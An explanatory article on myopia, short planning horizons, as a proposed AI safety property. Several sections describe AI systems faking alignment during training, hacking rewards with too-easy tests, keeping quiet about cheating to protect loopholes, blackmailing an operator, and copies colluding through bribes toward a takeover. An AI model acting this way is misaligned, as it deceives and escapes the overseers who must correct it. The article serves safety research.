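# Myopia in trained agents: short planning horizons as a safety property

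## What a short-sighted agent is

In AI safety, a myopic agent is a system that gives weight only to the near-term results of its actions. Researchers are interested in such agents because the behaviour they fear most from a capable AI system, deceiving its trainers or gathering power, requires giving up something now for a later benefit. They hope that a myopic system would have no reason for either behaviour. Much of the disagreement about this hope arises because "myopia" covers several different things, which can be distinguished only by looking closely at how AI systems learn.

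### Reward, return and discounting

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the method, divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and observes a new situation. Steps have no fixed length, and an action can be a voltage sent to a motor or a decision about going to graduate school.

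Actions affect later rewards as well as the next one. The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. When the charge is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Recharging earns nothing at that step, while waiting brings in a can now and then, so a robot that compared only immediate rewards would never recharge.

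To take account of such delayed effects, reinforcement learning uses the return, the sum of present and later rewards by which training reinforces an action. Later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return for the action at step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows immediately. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each further step of delay. The sum stops at the end of the episode, the stretch of actions that share a reward in training. In a board game, an episode is one game. Episode boundaries are less obvious for language models, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for checking its work, the task and the check are two episodes, even within one conversation. Several conversations that share one reward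 are a single episode.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 3. The later reward is weighted by γ², where γ is the agent's discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent waits. If γ is 0.5, it is worth 0.75, so the agent takes the 1. The choice flips where 3γ² = 1, at a γ of about 0.58. If γ is 0, the later reward is worth nothing, however large it is, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

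A discount factor above 0 shrinks distant rewards but never erases them. At 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent of its weight, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance is still worth about 5 and beats a reward of 1 now. A hard cutoff instead counts rewards up to a certain step and gives later ones no weight. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes, as a safety feature, an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. In the example, the 3 has no weight if the N steps cover only the immediate reward and the next one. If they cover one more reward, the 3 counts in full, provided there is no discounting within the N steps.

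An agent whose planning cutoff moves along with it can reverse its plans as time passes. For example, an agent that looks six steps ahead might have to choose between a reward of 1 in five steps and a reward of 3 in seven. At first only the smaller reward is within its horizon, so it plans for that one. One step later both are within its horizon, and it switches to the larger. An agent with a constant discount factor and no cutoff never reverses in this way, because the two rewards gain weight in the same proportion as they come nearer.

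The end of an episode is also a hard cutoff, because the return includes no reward from the next episode. Together, this cutoff and the discount factor set the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps ahead whose rewards can influence how training changes an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a discount factor of 0 gives a horizon of one step. How short a horizon has to be for safety depends on how much the agent can do within it. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), abramdemski objected that a system with a horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal in the next half.

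### Three meanings of "myopia"

Myopic training reinforces each action based only on feedback about that action or a short period after it. Myopic cognition is decision-making inside the trained system that gives no weight to results beyond a short span. A system shows short-sighted behaviour when it gives up a larger benefit later for a smaller one now. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 forum essay, warns that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. The essay adds that nobody yet has a precise account of myopic cognition.

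Training, reasoning and behaviour can each be short-sighted without the others being so. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for each answer separately. The chatbot might still have a goal about the distant future, and give good answers because bad ones would lead the developers to change it. Its training is myopic, but its reasoning looks far ahead, and so does its behaviour, since it passes up what it could have now. Farquhar and colleagues mention a much more ordinary example, which is that language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

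The planner with the N-step limit has myopic cognition without myopic training, because its designers write the limit into the planning calculation. And it need not behave short-sightedly. If each action influences only the immediate reward, an agent that maximises each immediate reward also gets the highest possible long-run return.

An agent can behave short-sightedly even when it plans far ahead. The can-collecting robot would do this if its developers trained it with a discount factor of 0.99, so that it planned over the whole working day, but its battery gauge read "high" when the charge was low. It would keep searching for cans until its battery ran flat. An onlooker would think it was ignoring the next hour, when the only fault was in the gauge.

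These cases matter when checking whether a system is myopic. evhub argues that verifying a property of behaviour requires testing every input, whereas inspecting the system's workings could verify a property of its internal mechanism. The post therefore describes myopia as a mechanism. The agent considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it, and an internal barrier keeps its search for good actions from extending beyond that question. Whether anyone can find such a barrier in a real neural network is a separate question.

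### Short-sightedness and incoherence

A strictly myopic agent is consistent. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a test case in which pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that seeks reward and discounts the next episode by a factor below 0.1 presses every time. A different agent might press when the instructions are in English but not when they are in French, though the rewards are the same. No single discount factor explains both choices, so this agent is incoherent, which is different from being short-sighted. The two are easy to confuse from outside because neither agent reliably carries out a long plan. But a developer can predict what the consistent agent will do and design around it, while the incoherent agent may pursue a long-run aim on some inputs. One measure of this kind of inconsistency is error incoherence, the share of a model's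 error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

An agent's aims can change between steps of the same episode. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical system that cares only about the return on its current action. When training gives one reward at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, every action has the same target, so the system behaves just like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. When rewards arrive at several points, the targets differ, and one step may work against another. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, suggests that a short-horizon system may be best thought of as a succession of distinct agents.

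Most of the safety argument depends on the boundary between episodes. A reward-seeker is a system whose final aim is high reward on the current episode, so it has no reason to influence later ones. A system with a beyond-episode goal does have a reason, because its goal concerns what happens after the current episode ends.

A system's aims can also differ from one input to another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whichever internal patterns led to reward when they were active. If grabbing trash earns reward when trash is near, the circuits that make the system grab nearby trash gain influence. A system can have many such patterns, each with its own trigger, and no long-run aim that unites them.

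Developers run many copies of a model at once, all with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a 2026 essay, considers whether a system that pursues reward would pursue it only for the one running copy or for every copy with its weights. It suggests that models may start out with the broader notion of self, since their training text usually refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name. The difference matters when a developer trains a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, on how it did a task. A model that pursues reward only for its own copy has every reason to admit cheating, but one that pursues reward for all copies may keep quiet so that the developers do not close the loophole.

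### Deceptive alignment and reward hacking

Deceptive alignment is behaving as trainers want during training in order to pursue a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates it with a robot on a small grid. The trainers want the robot to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. It will run five episodes, and the trainers can alter it only after each of the first two. A robot that knows these rules will go to A twice so that the trainers leave its goal alone, then go to B in the remaining three episodes. If it went to B at the start, they would change its goal to A, and it would reach B only once.

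Whether pretending is the better choice depends on the discount factor. If each episode of delay multiplies the value of a visit by 0.9, the three later visits are worth about 2.2, against 1 for going to B at once. At 0.5 they are worth only about 0.44, so going to B at once is better. The two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.68. A robot that counts only the current episode goes straight to B, which is the wrong corner, but the trainers see the mistake and can correct it. This is why the paper's conditions for deceptive alignment include a goal that extends across parameter updates, the adjustments that training makes to the system.

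Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Some of it takes a single step, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. In one of their examples, an agent writes tests for a program, earning reward if the tests are correct, and then writes the program that has to pass them. It can write tests that are correct but far too easy, then write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Training with an optimisation horizon of one step no longer reinforces the easy tests for the reward they bring later, but it does not address single-step reward hacking such as the chatbot's flattery.

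A system can hack its reward without aiming at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip". Conversely, a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. The paper's definition of reward-seeking is wider than the one described above because it includes models that try to please the grader as a means to some other end. Redwood Research widens the category differently, to include fitness-seekers, which aim at being reinforced or selected, or at something close to it such as reward.

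### How the idea developed

Part of the idea goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate highest and so leave long-term planning to the overseer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* set out the problem of deceptive alignment in June 2019. Two months later evhub linked this problem to myopia, arguing that a myopic agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, though myopia alone would not make a system acceptable. By 2021 *Open Problems with Myopia* had collected ways that argument might fail. *Scheming AIs* judged that using short-horizon systems for long-horizon work would be quite a bit safer than building a system with a long-run goal, but that people might well build the latter anyway. Language-model experiments came in January 2025 with MONA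 (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. That April *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* listed a limited planning horizon among possible safety measures and warned that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. Work in 2026 has examined the aims that training actually produces. In July Højmark and colleagues reported on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly sided with what it believed its grader preferred, even against the wishes of users and developers.

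## Theory: why a short horizon should remove reasons to deceive

### Deception as delayed gratification

A system that pretends to share its trainers' goal has to do their task well, and meanwhile it makes little progress on its own goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later. Power-seeking is similar, because money, computing capacity and influence take effort to acquire and benefit the agent only later, when it uses them. A myopic agent would disregard these later benefits, so it would have no reason to give up reward or spend effort now to get them.

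The later benefit can be enormous. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) point out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent that took over the world could give itself the highest possible reward for the rest of its existence. They regard this as the correct behaviour for a system that maximises long-run reward, not a malfunction. This behaviour illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

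Discounting removes the temptation only if it shrinks the later benefit enough. Consider an agent that can pursue its own goal openly and get 1 per step for ever. Alternatively, it can behave as its trainers want for ten steps, getting nothing by its own standards, and then get B per step for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the two options are worth:

Openly: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Pretending first: Bγ¹⁰ + Bγ¹¹ + … = Bγ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

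The agent pretends when Bγ¹⁰ is greater than 1, where B is the prize and γ is the discount factor. If B is 5, it pretends at any discount factor above about 0.85. The threshold falls to about 0.68 if B is 50 and to about 0.25 if B is a million. Each tenfold increase in the prize lowers the threshold by about a fifth.

The chance of getting caught matters too. If pretending works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, a prize of 50 is worth the same as a certain prize of 5, and the threshold goes back up to 0.85. But a big enough prize can make up for both poor odds and delay. A discount factor of 0.5 deters the agent from waiting ten steps for any prize up to 1,024 per step, but if the wait is three steps, it works only for prizes up to 8. Developers who rely on discounting therefore have to know roughly how much the agent could gain by deceiving them, and how soon.

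The agent could instead have a hard cutoff after N steps, with no discounting before it. If N is 10 or less, pretending earns nothing in the steps the agent counts, so the size of B makes no difference. If N is 20, the agent compares ten steps of B with twenty steps of 1, and pretends whenever B is above 2. The cutoff gives complete protection if it falls before the prize arrives, but very little if it falls well after. Developers no longer need to know how large the prize is, but they do need to know when the agent could first collect it.

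*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal with a long horizon, have some idea of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. The last two look hard to prevent. A system that forecasts technology stocks, for example, may need data about current AI, and could use the same data to work out its own situation. A mistaken belief that the threat will end is enough to meet the third condition. The horizon of the system's goal therefore looks like the most promising of the three to control.

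Acting early also matters because once a system, for purely strategic reasons, does exactly what training rewards, its real goal hardly affects its outputs. Training can then do little to change that goal, which may become fixed.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about an algorithm they call BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

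The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the episode's reward. Power in the outside world is therefore no use to it, however clever it is. It might still have an incentive to influence things inside the room.

Cohen and colleagues identify two gaps in this reasoning. First, the agent has to learn how the world works, so it might at first wrongly believe that outside events can raise its reward. Second, it could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, not what the operator typed. It might then trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both accounts of the reward fit everything the agent has seen, so more experience of the same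 sort will not settle which is right.

The solution is to make the agent initially favor world-models that need little memory during an episode. World-models are programs that predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get, and the agent considers a huge number of them. Each has ℓ memory cells for predicting events during an episode, and unlimited memory for calculations between episodes. The agent's initial confidence in a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut has to track only the room. A model in which the agent's actions change the outside world, and the outside world changes the reward, has to track more, so it starts at a disadvantage.

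The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who is not the operator and sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over shrinks towards zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that, with probability 1, the agent eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The second is a safety result about "benign" world-models, in which the reward does not depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As the designers make the memory penalty more severe, the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

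The results depend on several assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are among the possibilities the agent considers. This makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.
- Any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

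The safety proof depends mostly on the assumption that every accurate but dangerous model of the world needs more memory than the true one, and the evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at game-playing programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. That finding is far from establishing the assumption.

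The safety result also does not guarantee safety before the agent settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they do not prove it, and a 2021 follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, still offers only informal arguments.

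BoMAI's safety depends on the room as much as on the short horizon. If an agent had internet access and an episode lasted a day, it could gain control of its reward and collect it before the episode ended. BoMAI cannot do this because its episode ends before it can reach anything outside the room. The theorem therefore supports a cutoff that falls before the agent can benefit from gaining such control, and a physical barrier guarantees that timing.

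### Imitating a human

BoMAI still tries to get as much reward as it can within the episode. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a system with the more modest aim of answering as a human would, or as a large group of humans would after careful deliberation.

In this method, called imitative amplification, a human answers questions with the help of a model, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The human then uses the improved model to produce better answers, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited data, computing time and model size, the model would approach HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary, enormous tree of people in which each person can pass questions to others further down. The hope is that HCH would be safe because people do all the thinking in it. Hubinger accepts that this depends on who the people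 are and how they work, since they could go wrong by accident or on purpose.

In this setting, a myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close it comes to HCH's answer. A non-myopic model chooses its output for the consequences, including how easy the model's next task will be. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a model that writes a plan for a human and then has to imitate the human carrying it out. A very simple plan would make the human's behaviour easier to predict.

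This could lead a model to imitate badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores up to 1 for each imitation, depending on how closely it matches the human. A detailed plan, like one a human would write, scores 0.9 today, but the human's attempt to carry it out is hard to predict, so the model scores only 0.5 tomorrow. An oversimplified plan scores 0.6 today and 0.95 tomorrow. A model that maximizes its total score writes the simple plan (1.55 versus 1.4), while one that maximizes only today's score writes the detailed plan. Myopia makes the model more useful here as well as safer, an advantage Hubinger also notes.

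In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger, posting as evhub, explains that a myopic imitator may still reason at length about the distant consequences of its actions, because the humans it imitates would do so. It uses this reasoning only to work out which action they would take. The action may have effects years later, but the model does not choose it for those effects, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone to achieve them. As proof that such a system is possible, Hubinger cites LCDT, a decision rule from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that is designed to prevent deception. Hubinger doubts that the final solution will look much like LCDT, because designers would first have to specify exactly what counts as an "agent".

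Myopia might also be easier to check than honesty. A deceptive model may hide its reasoning from anyone who inspects it, so looking for deception directly could fail. Hubinger suggests looking instead for a simpler property that rules deception out, with myopia as a candidate. Overseers could inspect the model from time to time, or make the check part of training so that every update pushes the model away from deception before it starts. With the second approach, the model may learn to pass the check without being myopic.

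Hubinger later also identified long horizons as a major source of danger. In an early 2024 presentation, described in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. The estimates were 5 to 10% for simply scaling up models trained on existing data, and 10 to 15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a misaligned persona. These figures are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements.

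### Harm within the horizon, and honest mistakes

Some deception is rewarded immediately, like the chatbot's flattery, and a short horizon does not prevent it. BoMAI gets its reward when the operator finds an answer convincing, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues think people could manage this by trial and error. When an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can question the agent again, and in the next episode ask it for the best argument against its own proposal. This seems reasonable as long as someone discovers the mistake before anyone acts on it irreversibly.

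They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that the agent can affect the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. That works against an open threat, but not against harmful advice that the operator follows without realising its effects.

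Training a model to win approval brings similar problems, even if each answer earns its approval separately. Hubinger warns that such training directly encourages a model to fool the person judging it. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an extreme case in which a myopic agent has an incentive to alter its overseer's brain chemistry. Imitation avoids this incentive, but a commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a perfect copy of a deceptive process would also deceive. Hubinger agreed, and said that the solution is to choose something honest to copy.

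A short horizon also doesn't make a system competent. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that sincerely tries to imitate humans, sees one of them buying paperclips, and concludes that acquiring paperclips is what humans do. It then tries to turn the universe into paperclips. The agent has misunderstood the people it is trying to copy, but it has deceived nobody and is not waiting for any later reward.

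## Theory: how a short-sighted agent can still serve the distant future

An agent that gives no weight to later rewards may still give up reward now in a way that benefits a later version of itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores how this could happen, using the button that adds 1 to reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. Not pressing the button represents deception, which also gives up reward now for reward later, so developers want an agent that always presses it.

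In a long line of agents, one per episode, each wants only as much reward as possible in its own episode. Pressing adds 1 to an agent's own reward and takes 10 from the next agent's. If they all press, each gets −9, except the first, which gets 1 because no agent came before it. If they all refrain, each gets 0. But by the time an agent chooses, the previous agent's choice is in the past, so pressing always raises its reward by 1, either from 0 to 1 or from −10 to −9. Agents that look only at the effects of their own press will all press, and all but the first will be worse off than if everyone had refrained.

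One reader of the essay thought it odd that an action in one episode changes the reward in another, since training normally keeps episodes separate. The reply was that the link is deliberate, meant to expose a tendency that separate episodes would hide. Krueger and colleagues used the same device in experiments.

### Agents that choose alike

Superrationality is the idea that agents who reason the same way should expect to make the same choice, and so should choose whatever is best when all of them choose it. A superrational agent in the line gets −9 if every agent presses the button and 0 if none does, so it doesn't press. It does so for its own benefit, because if it refrains, it can be fairly confident that its predecessor refrained too, which is worth 10 to it in the current episode.

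The agents don't have to be perfect copies. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its predecessor refrained if it refrains itself, and a 45% chance if it presses. Refraining is then worth −4 on average, and pressing is worth 1 − 5.5 = −4.5. Since a press adds 1 and a predecessor's press subtracts 10, refraining looks better whenever the first chance exceeds the second by more than ten percentage points.

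The reasoning may fail if the agents know their places in the line. The first agent has no predecessor to match, so it presses. If the second knows this, it has nothing to gain by refraining, and the same goes for the third. The essay avoids the problem by assuming that each agent thinks it probably has predecessors.

It is less obvious what a deceptive AI system would gain from the restraint of its earlier versions. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that the system might owe its existence to that restraint, since a large update would probably turn a system that showed its real goal into a different one. Another possible gain is deployment, which is unlikely for any one version but might be very valuable to it.

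### Not knowing which step it is

Suppose that a press takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, instead of from the next agent. An agent that knows it is at step 40 will press, but one that has lost count has to consider that it may be past step 1,000 and lose 10 itself. If the probability of that is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p on average, which is negative when p is above 10%. In a run of 1,500 steps, an agent with no idea where it is would put p at a third and refrain. In a run of 1,100 steps, it would put p at about 9% and press.

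The agent cares only about its own reward at the present step, but does not know which step that is. This is a case of anthropic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which of several possible observers one is. The agent does not need a theory about what similar agents do.

The essay's second example is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The players, Alice and Bob, are both myopic, and the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other tried to do.

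| What they try to do | Rewards without a swap (Alice, Bob) | Average rewards with a 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

With the possible swap, Alice would be defecting against herself half the time, so cooperating is better for her whatever Bob does. She gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

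Without a swap, the rewards do not quite form a prisoner's dilemma, which requires defecting to be strictly better whatever the other player does. Here defecting is better against a cooperator, but both choices give −1 against a defector, so defection is only weakly dominant. Correcting this slip does not change the conclusion. If mutual defection gives each player 0, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a 50% chance of a swap still makes cooperation better whatever the other player does. In both versions, cooperation is better for any swap probability above one third.

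The worry is that an AI system that cannot tell training from deployment is in a similar position. It has to choose one way of behaving for both, and may decide that behaving well has little downside if it is in training and could bring a large benefit if it is not.

### Deferring to a past self

In another variation, the agent has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1. DEFERENCE gives the agent a reward of -1 and the previous episode's agent a reward of 10. An agent that already exists seems to have every reason to press STOP. But suppose the previous agent could decide whether to allow a successor, and would allow only one that it predicted would press DEFERENCE. The new agent might then press DEFERENCE because it suspects that it is a simulation its predecessor is running to make the prediction. Even without a simulation, it might press DEFERENCE if it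 thinks its predecessor could work out what it would do.

Decision theorists call this kind of problem counterfactual mugging. The agent pays because of what would have happened if it were not the sort of agent that pays. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the reason for paying as something like cooperating with one's past self.

With these numbers, an agent that defers and gets nothing back ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would presumably get if it never existed. So the mugging works only if the agent values existing for its own sake, or expects its own successor to defer, which would bring its total to 9. *Open Problems with Myopia* raises the concern that a deployed system might conclude that it exists only because systems like it stay loyal to the values of their earlier versions. It might then act partly on those values, especially where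 it gives up little by doing so.

A myopic agent may also refrain from pressing the button simply because of what it wants. An agent whose only goal is "do not press the button" never presses it, even though it has no interest in the future. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. The essay's more realistic example is an agent that wants, at each moment, to do well by the standards of its training. Such an agent would look perfect throughout training. The essay argues that training is unlikely to produce one, because the goal seems more complicated than most training objectives and training would have to reach it through small steps that each improve performance. Researchers studying fitness-seekers have since taken the possibility more seriously.

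### A deliberately limited decision theory

Superrationality and counterfactual mugging affect agents that choose the best general policy rather than the best single action. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory both recommend choosing in this way. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", which would have to meet five requirements:

- The agent always defects against copies of itself. It also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second box, containing a thousand, untouched.
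- It cheats on deals with agents it cannot communicate with. It may pretend to be the sort of agent that keeps such deals, but it cannot bind itself to do so.
- It never reasons about which observer it might be.
- It refuses every counterfactual mugging. In a card game, it shows a low card whenever that helps now, even if the habit gives away its high ones.
- It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one.

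Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what the action causes, meets the first, second and fourth requirements and might meet the third. It fails the fifth. Suppose a causal agent learns that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will examine it in an hour and then fill the boxes. Turning itself into a one-boxer now would cause the predictor to put in the million, so causal decision theory itself recommends the change. A strictly myopic agent has this reason only if the payoff also falls within its horizon, but even a short horizon could include a payoff about an hour away.

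The third requirement is harder to state than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, an agent can be quite sure who it is and also quite sure that it is in a simulation. Developers would need an agent convinced that it lives on an original planet, where no earlier intelligence arranged for its makers to exist. Nobody knows how to instil such a specific belief. The essay suggested that planning with only the most likely world-model, as BoMAI does, might help. It would help if the agent thought it might be in a simulation but probably wasn't. If the agent thought it probably was, this approach would make matters worse, because the agent would ignore the possibility that it wasn't.

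The same commenter doubted the whole approach of controlling systems more capable than people by keeping them stupid in selected ways. The respondent argued that such an agent would not be stupid by its own standards, and might think that agents who honour invisible deals are wasting reward. But the respondent conceded that agents that choose by policy would do better in the situations agents actually meet.

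Ordinary training may already supply some of the requirements. A later comment on the essay argues that today's reinforcement learning teaches reward-seekers to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and to refuse counterfactual muggings, provided their training includes similar situations. Training adjusts each action according to the reward that follows it, so a habit of giving up reward for a copy's benefit tends to disappear. Training that selects among whole agents, for example by running many and copying the most successful, could instead favour collusion. The commenter is more worried about agents that think they may be in a simulation, since training does little or nothing to discourage such thoughts, and about self-modification. Long reasoning may favour long-term values over short-term ones. As Redwood Research explains, an agent with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to pass that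 goal on to its future self, while an agent that wants only reward now has little reason to do so.

### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, offers a more definite proposal, called "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT). An ordinary causal agent plans with a diagram of what affects what, and follows the arrows from its decision to the results. An LCDT agent first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, and it counts its future self as another agent. It replaces each of those decisions with a fixed guess about what that agent will do. It makes these cuts only while choosing an action, so it can hold accurate beliefs about its effects on people the rest of the time.

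In one of the post's tests, an agent earns reward for matching a human's answers over a series of rounds. The agent knows the answers in advance, except in the last and most valuable round. In that round, the human copies the agent if the agent got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise answers at random. If, for illustration, there are three early rounds worth 1 each and a last round worth 10, answering the early rounds correctly earns 3 plus an even chance of 10, or 8 on average. Deliberately getting them wrong guarantees 10, so a causal agent does that. An LCDT agent assumes that its early answers cannot affect what the human does later, so it answers all the early rounds correctly and can only guess in the last.

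A second test more closely resembles deceptive alignment. In the simplest version, the agent passes through one training stage and one deployment stage and cannot tell them apart. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating in both earns nothing. If the agent cooperates with probability p at each stage, its expected reward is (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 3/8, so the best policy is to behave well in training three times out of eight. The post gives the chance of defecting as one third, but that is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs. An LCDT agent always defects. It assumes that it cannot influence the training stage's overseer, so its choice seems to matter only in deployment, where defecting earns 4. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because the trainers then see the defection while they can still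 correct it.

LCDT also removes the reason for self-modification. A causal agent that imitates HCH, the imaginary tree of people consulting one another, would change itself if that could make its internal model of HCH easier to predict. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this, because any benefit would come through its later self. The post assumes that the agent will then do nothing, since that takes the least effort. But the agent also has no reason to avoid changing itself, so a small side benefit that involved no agent, such as freeing some memory, could lead it to do so. A weaker version of LCDT, which lets the agent consider its influence on one further decision before the cut, does not help. An agent using this version deceives in the matching test and modifies itself in almost every test that permits it.

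LCDT makes an agent much less useful. An LCDT agent cannot ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request will have no effect. It is also indifferent between good and bad answers if a person judges them. Shimi and Hubinger therefore recommend LCDT mainly for simulating systems such as HCH, where the agent has to predict people without influencing them. Even this may be difficult, because a detailed simulation of people could contain agents, which the LCDT agent would assume it cannot influence.

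The safety guarantee also has gaps, because it depends on the agent's diagram labelling every agent correctly. If the diagram represents a person as made up of mechanical parts, none of them an agent, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent is free to deceive that person. The post expresses the hope that models trained on human writing will pick up the concept of an agent. It also notes that people tend to see agents where there are none, which would be an error on the safe side.

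An LCDT agent can also make long-term plans, as long as the causal path from action to result doesn't pass through an agent. It could start building a paperclip factory today if it strongly expected to continue the work tomorrow. It can't intend to influence its later self, but it can make the world more convenient for that later self, whose behaviour it treats as fixed.

A researcher who works on counterfactual planning commented that some incentives to mislead would remain. For example, a footballer who kicks better to the left might kick right because the goalkeeper has learned to expect a kick to the left. The reply was that such a kick hardly counts as deception. Overall, the researcher judged LCDT, a hard time limit and steep discounting to be equally useful and equally imperfect.

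### Rewards from the distant future

A myopic agent could also serve the distant future because other people or systems give it a reason to, rather than because of its own reasoning or goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that fitness-seekers are often easy to bribe because it takes little to satisfy them. If one copy of a model acquired an ambitious goal, it could promise the other copies reward for helping it take control, perhaps through a shared memory. The promise would be believable as long as the takeover looked feasible, since keeping it would take almost none of the winner's resources.

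More speculatively, the bribe might work without any message. Whoever ends up in power, human or AI, could use records of past episodes to reward the actions that helped. They could also simulate present-day systems and give rewards inside the simulations, so a system today could not be sure whether it was in one. Redwood Research calls this second method "anthropic capture". A system that expected either kind of reward might start serving the likely winner now. In the worst case, according to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers would become as hostile as systems that had wanted power from the start.

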